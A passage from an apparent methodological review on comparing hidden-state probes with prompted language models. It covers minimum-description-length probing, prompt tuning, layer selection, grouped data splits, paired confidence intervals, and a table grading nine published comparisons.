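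Small samples vary, so each training-set size needs several draws of the labelled examples. In the study by Liang and colleagues, probes trained on Llama's hidden states with 400 labels had a standard deviation of 0.022 in macro-F1 over three draws. The variation would probably be much larger with 16 labels.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, show how to summarise such a curve in one number. They imagine a sender who has the inputs and the labels, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks:

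1. The first block has t₁ labels, which cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses that probe's probabilities to compress the next block.
4. They retrain on the larger set and repeat until the receiver has every label.

The total length of the message is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

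where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. In the experiments of Voita and Titov, the first block is 0.1 per cent of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the total sent so far. A probe that learns from few examples makes good predictions early and saves bits on everything that follows, so a short message means that the label is easy to learn from the representation.

Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word has a random but fixed tag. With ELMo's first layer above the input and a flexible probe, accuracy differed modestly between real parts of speech (97.5 per cent) and random tags (91.9), but message length differed more than fivefold (96 kilobits against 515). On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent against 93.7), but their message was still much longer (302 kilobits against 173). The probe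 could memorise the random tags, but it needed far more data to do so.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that usable information and description length complement each other. Usable information depends on the best predictor in a family, regardless of how many labels it takes to find that predictor. Both measures matter in the sketches, where boosted trees nearly matched the probe but needed far more labels.

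Voita and Titov use the method only for probes, but it could also score a prompt. The language model would predict each block with the earlier labels in its context. For the first block, it could use its probabilities without any labels in context, instead of a fixed log₂ K bits per label. One would need to correct the model's overconfidence first, because log loss is high for confident mistakes. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits, compared with 3 bits for guessing uniformly among eight classes.

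### A fair chance for the prompt

The prompt should state the rules that define the labels. Otherwise, researchers may mistake an unfamiliar convention for knowledge that the model can't express. They can check this by giving the prompt to a few people. If those people can't reproduce the labels from it, as would presumably happen with the clinical claims, researchers have no reason to expect the model to. Choo and colleagues stated their rules, so the gap they found is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

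Researchers should also tune the prompt as thoroughly as the probe. Choo and colleagues chose among Llama's 32 layers separately for each of their three questions (selecting layers 14, 7 and 16), but they used one fixed prompt. Researchers can vary the prompt's wording, the choice and order of examples, whether the options are words or letters, and whether they score the text or the probabilities. A fair comparison would give each method a similar number of trials on the same validation data.

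Researchers should also test the prompted model when it can reason before answering. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the model failed to use information it had or needed more than one forward pass to compute the answer. Reasoning takes extra computation, so they should report the number of tokens along with the score. Generating 1,000 tokens each time may be impractical for a monitor that checks every message, and a probe would then be preferable even if it were slightly less accurate. Choo and colleagues switched off Qwen 3's optional thinking mode when they recorded its hidden states, to treat all four models alike, and they list models with reasoning modes as an open question. A complete comparison would also test a probe at the end of the reasoning.

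Finally, the study needs a fine-tuned reference, the same model trained to answer in text with the same labels as the probe. Without it, researchers could conclude that a model can't express something when it only needs a little training, as was the case with the sketches and the phone screens.

### Layers, splits and intervals

Using the test data to choose which layer to probe inflates the probe's score. If every layer were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 32 would score about two standard errors above its true accuracy by luck. With 920 test cases and an accuracy of 90 per cent, that is about 2 percentage points. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual effect is smaller.

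Choo and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the layer on validation data. Shapira and colleagues averaged over a fixed range of layers, so they didn't have to choose one. Liang and colleagues used 75 per cent of their sketches for training and 25 per cent for testing, with none for validation. They took the layer with the highest probe score, so they seem to have chosen it on the test data, and they acknowledge that their intervals don't reflect this choice. With eight layers and 2,000 test pairs, this choice could add at most about 1.5 points to the probe's score, which is negligible beside gaps of 35 points or more.

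Related cases, such as counties in one state, should all go in either the training set or the test set. A random split puts some in each, which helps the probe but not a prompt without examples, and so widens the gap between them. Choo and colleagues, for instance, kept all eight queries about one scenario in the same set.

The interval should be for the difference between the methods on the same cases. Let b be the share of cases that only the probe gets right and c the share that only the prompt gets right. For n independent cases, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is

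√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

Suppose the probe is right on 80 per cent of 1,000 cases and the prompt on 77 per cent. If they usually fail on the same cases, so that only the probe is right on 5 per cent and only the prompt on 2 per cent, the standard error of the gap is 0.8 points and the gap is clearly different from zero. If their errors are unrelated, those shares rise to 18.4 and 15.4 per cent, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. Separate confidence intervals for the two accuracies can't distinguish these situations because they don't take into account how often the probe and the prompt fail on the same cases.

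The formula assumes that cases are independent. When they are related, researchers can resample whole groups instead. Choo and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples, keeping or dropping each scenario's queries together, and measured the gap in each. For Llama, the gap was 26.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 23.4 to 28.6. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the interval doesn't show whether comparing four examples with 1,600 is fair.

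The last requirement is to test both methods on data that differ from the probe's training data. Unlike a prompt without examples, a probe can learn a pattern that holds only in its own dataset. For Buckmann and colleagues, training the probe on data from other countries was enough to reverse the usual result. Choo and colleagues did not fully meet this requirement, because they did not test the written answers on the deceptive queries.

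### Grading the comparisons

The table shows how well nine comparisons follow four of these rules. Under "equal labels", "partly" means the written answers drew on as many labels as the probe did in only some tests, usually after fine-tuning. Under "different test data", it means only the probes were tested on different data.

| Comparison | Same model and input | Equal labels | Prompt tuned | Different test data |
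|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues, Gemma read two ways | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shapira and colleagues, Observers and Gemini | no | no | partly | yes |
| Buckmann and colleagues, economic statistics | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gekhman and colleagues, factual questions | partly | no | partly | no |
| Liang and colleagues, engineering sketches | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Choo and colleagues, what a request needs | partly | no | no | partly |
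| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, failed steps | partly | partly | no | yes |
| McKenzie and colleagues, high-stakes conversations | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Tillman and Mossing, monitoring with GPT-4o | yes | partly | no | yes |

None of the nine satisfies all four rules. The two that come closest are the Gemma comparison, which used a single prompt, and the study of economic statistics, in which the main probes had labels that the prompts lacked. The researchers could correct the second problem with data they already have by fitting a regression to Llama's written answers with the same training counties, then adding the hidden states.
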